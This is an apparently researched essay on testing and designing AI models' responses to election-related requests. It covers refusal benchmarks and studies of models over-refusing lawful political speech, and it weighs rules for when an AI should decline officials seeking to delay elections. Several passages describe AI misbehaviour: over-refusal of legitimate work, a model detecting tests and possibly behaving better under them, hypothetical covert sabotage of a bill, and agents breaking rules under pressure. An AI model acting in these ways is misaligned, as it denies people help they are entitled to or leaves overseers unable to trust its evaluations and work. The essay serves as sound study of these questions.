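Anthropic tests Claude with 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections, based on how people use it. In April 2026 the company reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had responded appropriately to 100% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Claude Opus 5, released in July, refused every harmful request. It refused 0.17% of the legitimate ones through the developer interface and none on Anthropic's website.

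The models made more mistakes in longer conversations. In April, simulated users tried to get help step by step with influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to manipulate public opinion with fake personas or fabricated content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time.

For Opus 5, Anthropic added a broader set of twelve scenarios in which the simulated user gradually asks for more. In one, the user wants to target voters by psychological profile, and in another, the user wants to clone an elected official's voice. Anthropic ran each scenario ten times, and Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of the 120 conversations. The company's other recent models scored between 88% and 93% through the developer interface, too close to rank them with confidence.

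Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 more often identified when a harmless-looking part of a request could serve a harmful purpose. For example, it declined to write tweets in the voices of several fictional people reacting to a debate, because someone could use them to fake public support. This caution can protect voters, but it would be over-refusal if a novelist or satirist asked for the same tweets.

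These tests probably measure Claude's resistance to voter deception better than its treatment of officials who change the election rules. The multi-turn scenarios that Anthropic describes involve propaganda, impersonation and voter targeting. A company that bases its test questions on how most people use its model will also include very few requests like those an interior ministry might make.

Anthropic's broader audit of Opus 5 includes a more relevant measure, "undermining liberal democracy". It covers willing help with election tampering, coups (including those by leaders already in office), and politically motivated surveillance or intimidation by a government. Two AI models probed Opus 5 in about 3,200 sessions, and an AI judge scored its behaviour, applying nearly every measure to every session even where it was unlikely to be relevant. A low average could therefore mean mainly that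 most sessions had nothing to do with democracy. Anthropic considers the scores useful mostly for comparing models.

The audit also measures whether a model accepts claims of authority it cannot verify. An official telling Claude that a court had already approved an election delay would be one such claim. Anthropic does not report a separate result for elections, so a good average score might come from quite different cases.

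A model may also behave better when it can recognise a test. The UK's AI Security Institute paired examples from real use with tests that imitated them, and Opus 5 picked out the real one 95% of the time. The institute was studying sabotage of AI research, so the figure may not apply to elections, but it is a reason to be careful about near-perfect scores.

### When models refuse the wrong people

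Refusals can also hurt the people election guarantees are meant to protect. Training a model to refuse harmful requests often makes it refuse harmless ones that look similar. In a 2025 comparison of 32 models, Cui and colleagues found that safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a correlation of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Anthropic's figures suggest that a developer can largely avoid this trade-off on familiar election questions. In other tests, models wrongly refused much more often when people wanted to criticise a government or organise against its policies.

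Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests from ordinary citizens for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Six of their 18 topics concern elections, including redistricting, voter ID and a proposal about term length. Half of the requests are for help organising other people, for example through a petition or protest, and the rest are only for help writing something. Each request has three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, with the wording otherwise the same.

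The four Chinese-developed models refused 86% of the requests about China and 24% of those about foreign democracies. Kimi, for example, explained how to organise a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but directed a user to official channels when the same petition concerned Chinese cities. The models also refused 42% of requests that opposed a government policy without organising anyone. Three of the four did so even though they could recognise that such requests involved no organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping, they labelled 95% of these correctly.

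The four US-developed models refused none of the requests about foreign democracies but 23% of those about China. Across all three settings, the published estimates imply that they refused about 22% of requests to organise against a government policy and about 8% of requests to organise for one. A citizen opposing a longer presidential term could therefore get less help than a citizen supporting it. Liu and colleagues did not publish results by topic, so it isn't clear whether this happened with the requests about terms.

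Counting refusals can also understate the problem. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese-developed models gave evasive or heavily qualified answers to 23% of the political requests, compared with 2% in English. The study's main measure did not count such partial help as refusal, but a citizen who needed a petition might find these answers nearly as useless as a refusal.

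The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found a similar difference in how models treat political criticism. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), it asked models to write critical flyers and poems. On average, they refused 34% of requests about places with restrictive speech rules and 14% of requests about places with permissive ones. The Board tested ten commercial models, according to Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern*, a repost of an Associated Press story. Claude declined to write a pamphlet criticising China's leader, Thailand's king or Saudi Arabia's crown prince.

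Some of these refusals might keep a user out of legal trouble, but they could also affect exiles, foreign journalists and anyone else outside the ruler's reach. The Board warns that applications built on these models could unintentionally spread restrictions on speech. In a country with restrictive rules, a model might help a registrar write a script that deletes voters from the rolls, then refuse to help a voter write a flyer opposing the deletions. No study has tested those two requests together.

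### Do any tests cover the three acts?

None of these tests reports a separate result for bills that delay elections, challenges to candidates or the cleaning of voter rolls. Live in the Future describes Hall's scenarios as including the suppression of voter registration, which may be similar, and some of the twelve election requests that Liu and colleagues used might be too. But the published scores combine these requests with others about surveillance, censorship and coups.

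Readers would still learn little from a separate score for the three acts if the test used only obviously abusive requests, such as "rig the election," which are easy to refuse. The lawful and unlawful versions of a request often differ by only one date or document. Anthropic does include legitimate requests in its test, but its examples are campaign material and civic engagement resources, which a model can easily tell apart from election misinformation.

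A score of 100% on Anthropic's test therefore doesn't show that Claude would refuse to draft a decree setting Senegal's election for December but would help draft one setting it for March. A very low rate of over-refusal also doesn't show that Claude would help South Africa's electoral commission ask a court for more time.

A more useful test would pair requests that differ in only one legally important fact. One pair could give a model Senegal's constitution and a decree setting an election either before or after the president's term ends. Another could ask for the same program to systematically remove voters from a US state's rolls, either 100 or 30 days before a federal election. A third could use the same criminal judgment against a candidate, with or without an appeal pending, under a law that disqualifies candidates only after a final conviction. A model would pass only if it handled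 both requests in a pair correctly, so it couldn't score well by always refusing or always helping.

The test would also have to measure more than refusals. If a registrar asks for a script that deletes every match and a model writes one that marks the matches for human review, PowerBench would probably count that as help, the same as a script that deletes them. Hall's scale gives some credit for resisting part of a request, but it scores the response to a single scenario, so it would miss work that an office had split among several conversations. To find out whether the model's caution made any difference, a test would have to examine the finished program and count how many eligible voters it removed.

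## Should an AI refuse on the strength of these guarantees, and under what rule?

Before anyone can grade a model on pairs of election requests, they have to decide which requests it should refuse. To decide that, they need an argument for refusing at all, and a rule the model can apply using only the official's message and whatever it can look up.

### The argument for refusal

The argument has three premises:

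1. Regular elections let citizens correct other abuses of power.
2. People who are taking that remedy away should not get help with it.
3. An AI can decline to help without taking any power itself.

If these are true, an AI should refuse to help anyone do away with regular elections.

Hungary's recent election supports the claim that elections correct other abuses. After winning a two-thirds majority in 2010, Viktor Orbán rewrote the constitution and reshaped the courts, the state media and the electoral system. Voters removed him in April 2026, after 16 years in power. Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026) reports that with nearly all votes counted, Péter Magyar's Tisza party had won 138 of the 199 seats, enough to amend the constitution Orbán had written.

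But this correction took a long time, and many rulers run less risk of losing than Orbán did. Rudolphina's *The third wave of autocratisation*, an article on the Democracy Report 2026, notes that elections often remain formally intact while governments weaken the media and other checks on their power. Latinoamérica21's *Voting is no longer enough* adds that freedom of expression declined in 44 countries in 2025, and that undemocratic governments are getting better at holding elections with no real uncertainty about the result. An election the government can't lose corrects very little, so the premise is a reason to protect electoral competition as well as election dates. Elections also correct only the abuses that enough voters object to, so a mistreated minority may still need the courts.

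A model can help draft a bad tax and let voters judge it, because the next parliament can repeal it. Voters can't reverse a bill that cancels an election in the same way, because it takes away the vote they would use to do so. An AI can therefore refuse to help with such a bill and still consistently help with many other policies its developers dislike.

Officials have never been entitled to this kind of help from people either. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, an agent must obey only lawful instructions. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, notes that several South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse.

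The guarantees are a reason to refuse only help with taking elections away. A government that has overstayed its term still runs hospitals, so a model can help its health ministry plan vaccinations. The guarantees are a weaker reason to refuse help with short delays, because voters who wait four more weeks can still remove the government.

For the most part, an AI can decline without taking power. If a model won't draft the adviser's bill, the adviser can write it or ask a colleague. The model has not changed a law or chosen a winner. It would be taking power if it pretended to cooperate and hid a flaw in the bill, or if it locked a registrar out of the voter database.

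However, one developer's rule can produce the same refusal in every ministry that uses its model. If a government had replaced most of its legal staff with that model, the refusal would work more like a veto. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly worry that if one district judge could change how every law-following AI interprets the law, a single mistake would spread to all of them. They suggest sending such disputes to panels of randomly chosen judges. Developers' refusal rules have no comparable check, which is a reason to keep them narrow and publish them.

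### Should a company tell an elected government what to do?

Hall also presents the case against making models refuse authoritarian requests. On this view, AI is a normal technology, and the people who use it should decide what it does. A request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could come from an ordinary agency or a repressive one, and the model can't distinguish the two. Democracies already have elected governments and legal systems to decide what officials may do, so private companies should not override them. Hall thinks both sides are partly right.

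This argument came up in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to remove two restrictions from its Pentagon contract, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to The Daily Economy's *Anthropic vs. The Pentagon*, the Pentagon reportedly wanted the models for "any lawful use". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk.

Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, agrees with both restrictions but argues that Anthropic should not set them, because nobody elected the company's leaders and their successors could quietly change the terms. Gantt also fears that private limits make voters and legislators less likely to demand public ones. Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, argues that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian, and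 he thinks elected leaders should make that decision.

Wiblin (2026) replies that a company can decline to take part in something without governing anyone, and that a democracy must let people refuse work they oppose. He cites a poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported AI companies restricting military use as said the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll doesn't settle much, because Luckey could answer that the public should act through its representatives.

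A better reply is available when the request concerns elections. Officials have the authority to decide because voters chose them for a limited period. "The elected government should decide" is a poor argument for helping a president stay past that period, because the voters' mandate would have ended. The limit also comes from the constitution, not a company. Gantt wants public law to set the limits on government, and an entrenched guarantee of elections is public law.

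O'Keefe and colleagues similarly argue that in a republic, law is a more legitimate constraint on AI than values chosen by developers, who are a very small part of the population. In its national security principles, OpenAI leaves many hard tradeoffs to governments, but only as long as those governments are accountable to their publics and act within the rule of law. A government that cancels elections no longer meets that condition.

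This reply doesn't resolve Luckey's point about interpretation, because a developer still has to choose which constitutional provisions its model will apply and how to interpret them. A developer could also drop the rule in its next model, perhaps under government pressure. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) describe a broad US federal effort to influence the values in AI models, and argue that regulating the contents of the documents that set those values raises First Amendment problems.

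Legislators may have more freedom to set rules for the AI that governments use. Forethought suggests requiring these systems not to help undermine the constitutional order, though it admits this would be hard to assess. Such a law would answer much of Gantt's objection, because elected representatives would have written the rule.

Hall's objection is much stronger when a parliament wants to raise the number of votes a party needs to win seats, or require voters to show ID. The legislators asking are still within their term, and voters can punish them at the next election. A model should normally help with these bills, even if its developer thinks they are bad for democracy.

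### Missing facts and unreliable courts

A model often lacks the facts it would need to judge a request. This objection is much stronger when the request concerns candidates or voter rolls than when it concerns extending a fixed term.

Hall would like models to see more of the systems they help build. Government contracts often prevent AI companies from keeping any data, as Forethought notes. There may therefore be nobody outside the government who can catch a mistake afterwards. That makes a refusal at the time more valuable, but a developer might also never learn that its model had wrongly refused to help during a flood.

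**A court may have approved the act.** O'Keefe and colleagues discuss having AI agents follow their best prediction of what a court would decide. An AI that relied only on its own reading of the law might reach a very unusual conclusion and act on it in thousands of offices. The prediction would need some restrictions, because an AI should not treat an act as lawful on the grounds that a judge is easy to bribe or the president might grant a pardon.

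Predictions of how a court would rule are least useful when no court is likely to hear the case, and some rules that bind governments almost never come before a court. Such predictions can also be wrong, as one based on earlier Senegalese rulings would have been in January 2024.

The government's own lawyers can't fill the gap. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require government AI agents to reject such an interpretation. If a model had to accept every one, a president could authorise an overstay in office by issuing a memo. A promise to allow "any lawful use" has the same problem, because the official who wants the help may also be the one who declares it lawful.

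The government may control the court. A developer could tell its model to follow only independent courts, but the model would then have to assess the independence of the courts in every country it works in. It would make mistakes, and governments would reasonably complain about them.

According to *Position*, respect for the rule of law does not require an AI to carry out every lawful request. So a model can accept that a ruling has legal force, tell the official so, and still decline to draft the decree that relies on it. It should do this rarely, because if it declined whenever it disagreed with a judgment, officials would have good reason to see it as a rival court.

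Judges and officials can also misapply entrenched principles, as in Turkey's party bans and the Czech ruling against an early election. In *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy*, Suteu argues that the risk of misuse is greatest in incomplete or fragile democracies, which are also the most likely to adopt unamendable clauses. A model could avoid most of these mistakes by relying only on guarantees of elections and terms, and by using them only to refuse help with extending power. It could not then cite the principle of democracy as a reason to help ban a party, and it would have helped the Czech parliament hold its early election.

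The restriction also helps with O'Keefe and colleagues' worry that AI which strictly follows the law would become a tool of repression in an autocracy, where the ruler makes the law. *Blind Refusal* (2026) gives an example of how strict obedience can go wrong even without an autocrat. A volunteer who wanted to leave water in the desert for refugees, which a new law treated as aiding illegal entry, asked GPT-5.4 Mini Thinking how to disable a truck's GPS transponder, and the model refused. Election guarantees mostly restrain people in power, so a model can uphold them without also enforcing every law those people pass.

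### Four possible rules

Suppose a developer wants to write one of these rules into the instructions for its model:

- **The free-elections rule:** refuse whatever violates free, periodic elections.
- **The end-of-term rule:** refuse help that keeps officials in office past the term for which voters elected them.
- **The listed-conditions rule:** help with a delay only if it meets certain conditions.
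- **The court rule:** follow the competent court, or predict its decision if it hasn't ruled.

How well the listed-conditions rule works depends on which conditions it lists. A reasonable version might require that the constitution allows the delay, that voting is impossible or dangerous because of something the incumbents did not cause, that the draft sets a new election date or a date for deciding again, and that a court can review the decision.

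The five requests below resemble cases from several countries, simplified so that each has a fairly clear answer.

A Senegal-type delay would postpone a presidential election by ten months, although nothing prevents the vote and the constitution forbids lengthening the president's term. No court has ruled yet. In the pandemic delay, a parliament wants to postpone local elections by four months and keep councillors in office until a fixed new date, which its constitution allows in an emergency. The court-approved overstay is closer to what happened in the DR Congo. The government has failed to organise an election, a court has ruled that the president may stay until a successor takes office, and an aide wants a decree that relies on the ruling.

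In the candidate challenge, a lawyer at an electoral commission asks for a memo on whether an opposition mayor's conviction makes the mayor ineligible to run. In the roll-matching case, an analyst asks for a script that compares the voter roll with a list of people who have moved and deletes every match.

| Request | Best answer | Free-elections rule | End-of-term rule | Listed-conditions rule | Court rule |
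|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal-type delay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Possible error: help, after a wrong prediction |
| Pandemic delay | Help | Possible error: refuse | Error: refuse | Help | Help, if the prediction is right |
| Court-approved overstay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, if the model can tell who caused the delay | Error: help |
| Candidate challenge | Help with an honest memo | Possible error: refuse | Does not apply | Does not apply | Help, but also with an unfair ban if the courts approve it |
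| Roll-matching script | Help, but mark records for review | Possible error: refuse, or help without review | Does not apply | Does not apply | Possible error: help without review, since there is usually no ruling |

The free-elections rule is the only one that states what the guarantees are meant to protect, but it mostly repeats the question. Applying it requires deciding whether a four-month delay or a 1% error rate "violates" free elections, and two models could cite the rule for different answers. The rule would probably also lead models to refuse requests that sound alarming, such as a challenge to an opposition candidate, and to miss violations that look like routine data work.

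The end-of-term rule is much easier to apply, and it is useful in some disputed cases. Zimbabweans elected their president and parliament in 2023 for five years, so a model following the rule would decline to help extend those terms to 2030, even before the Constitutional Court ruled. It would help with an amendment that lengthened only future terms.

The rule's main fault is that it has no exception for emergencies. A model applying it would refuse to help Ukraine's parliament extend martial law, or to help a flooded country keep its legislators in office for another month. The rule also wouldn't cover a change like Togo's, which moved most of the president's powers to a new office, because such a change doesn't require anyone to stay past the end of a term.

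With a list of conditions, a model can help in both emergencies, but only if the developer writes the list carefully. If the list required a fixed election date for every delay, the model would refuse Ukraine's request. The list could instead accept a date for reconsidering the delay, but a government could then renew its emergency for years. Officials who have read the list can also write their drafts to fit it, by describing an emergency in the preamble and adding a date. The hardest condition to fake is that incumbents did not cause the delay. This condition also distinguishes Ukraine from the DR Congo better than their similar clauses on outgoing presidents do. However, it is difficult for a model to check, because a government that wants a delay can prepare for the election slowly.

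The court rule has the most obvious claim to legitimacy, and it works well once an independent court has decided. A model following it would have stopped helping with a February election in South Africa after the judges refused the delay. The rule is less reliable while a case is pending, when officials are most likely to want drafts, and it fails when judges approve whatever the president wants.

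A combination of the rules would make fewer errors than any of the four alone. The model would start with the end-of-term rule and make an exception if a delay met the listed conditions. If a court ruled against the delay, the model would stop helping with it. If a court approved it, the model would treat the ruling as strong evidence of what the law allows, but would not have to help a president benefit from the government's own failure to hold an election.

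Treating the two kinds of ruling differently is somewhat unfair to governments, but it is justified because wrongly helping can do more harm than wrongly refusing. A government that is refused can use its own lawyers, whereas wrongly helping it may cause voters to lose the means of removing the people who asked. This argument is weaker when a government has few lawyers or faces a real disaster, so the model should still help with delays that meet the conditions.

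Neither the end-of-term rule nor the list of conditions covers requests about candidates or voter rolls, so a model needs the more specific rules on disqualification and list maintenance.

A developer also has to decide which country's law the model should apply. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, list several options, including the law of the place where the servers, the developer, the user or the people affected are located, and ask who should choose among them. For elections, the sensible choice is the law of the country holding the election, even if a consultant in Paris sends the request to a server in Virginia. Kolt and colleagues also describe legal compliance as a "lower bound", so a model could refuse some lawful requests too, such as a request to help plan voter intimidation that no statute covers.

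Writing the rule down may not be enough to make an AI follow it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as company purchasing assistants that had to follow regulations. Financial incentives, demands from managers and pressure from employees each led to large compliance failures, even though the rule was in the model's instructions. Stating the penalty could also backfire, because a model might decide that breaking the rule was worth the penalty. Purchasing is very different from constitutional law, but a ministry adviser can apply the same kinds of pressure by telling the model that the minister needs the bill tonight.

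Developers should also be careful not to apply a good rule too strictly. Participants in the Institute for Law & AI workshop discussed how automated compliance can make a rule far harsher than its drafters intended. Election laws contain many small deadlines, and officials sometimes miss them by a day. A model that refused to help with any election held outside the usual period would have obstructed the Senegalese judges' solution in 2024.

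### Responses short of refusal

A model can usually do better than draft everything or refuse everything, and it can start by asking for the legal basis. When the interior ministry adviser asks for the bill that delays the general election, the model can ask which article allows parliament to stay in office for the extra ten months. If there is a real emergency provision, the adviser can easily name it. If the adviser instead replies that the governing party has the votes, the model can explain why that isn't enough.

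Asking for legal authority places little burden on an honest official, provided the model asks only when the answer would affect what it does. Officials would soon stop using a model that asked for legal authority before correcting the spelling in an election notice. The model also has to check the answer, since the adviser could cite an article that no longer exists or misreport a judgment.

The AI can also explain the constitutional problem. The adviser may be a junior official who has not noticed that the bill extends a term the constitution protects, and a clear explanation could give them something to show their superior. Participants in the Institute for Law & AI workshop discussed designing AI to calm the situation when a user asks it to break the law. An explanation is more likely to do so if it doesn't accuse the adviser of plotting a coup.

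But a warning attached to a finished bill does very little to stop an adviser who already knows about the problem, because the adviser can delete it and send the bill to parliament. The explanation might even help a determined government find a different route, although the constitution is public and the government's lawyers can read it themselves. If the draft would clearly violate the guarantee, the model should explain the problem and refuse to write the bill.

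**Helping with a lawful alternative** is often the most useful response. The model could offer to draft a bill that schedules the election before the term ends, funds temporary polling stations or lets displaced people vote elsewhere. If the ministry believes a delay is unavoidable, the model could draft an application asking a court to permit it.

A model that won't write the bill can still help a lawyer present the best case for an extension in court, so long as it doesn't invent facts or hide a contrary judgment. The court application may contain the same arguments as a memo defending the delay, but judges will hear the other side before they decide. Governments are entitled to argue their case, and courts make better decisions when both sides argue well. The bill, once passed, would keep people in office without anyone having tested the argument.

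Looking for lawful alternatives is risky because, as O'Keefe and colleagues warn, AI designed to follow the law will have reasons to search for gaps in it. Asked for a lawful way to keep the president in power, a capable model might suggest an office like Togo's new one, or point out that the constitution protects the president's term but not the election calendar. The model should offer alternatives that solve the problem the adviser describes, such as damaged polling stations. If the only problem is that the president would have to leave, the only lawful alternative it can offer is to explain how the president could run again, if the constitution allows it.

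When a model declines, it should say so plainly and name the part it won't do. The adviser can then correct a factual mistake or take the question to a lawyer. Secretly writing a weak draft would deny them that chance, and would make officials distrust the model's work on legitimate delays too. The model shouldn't decide on its own to send the request to journalists or the opposition. Forethought proposes that governments log their use of AI and have suspicious behaviour flagged to oversight bodies such as congressional committees, but legislators would have to set up that system and decide who sees the records.
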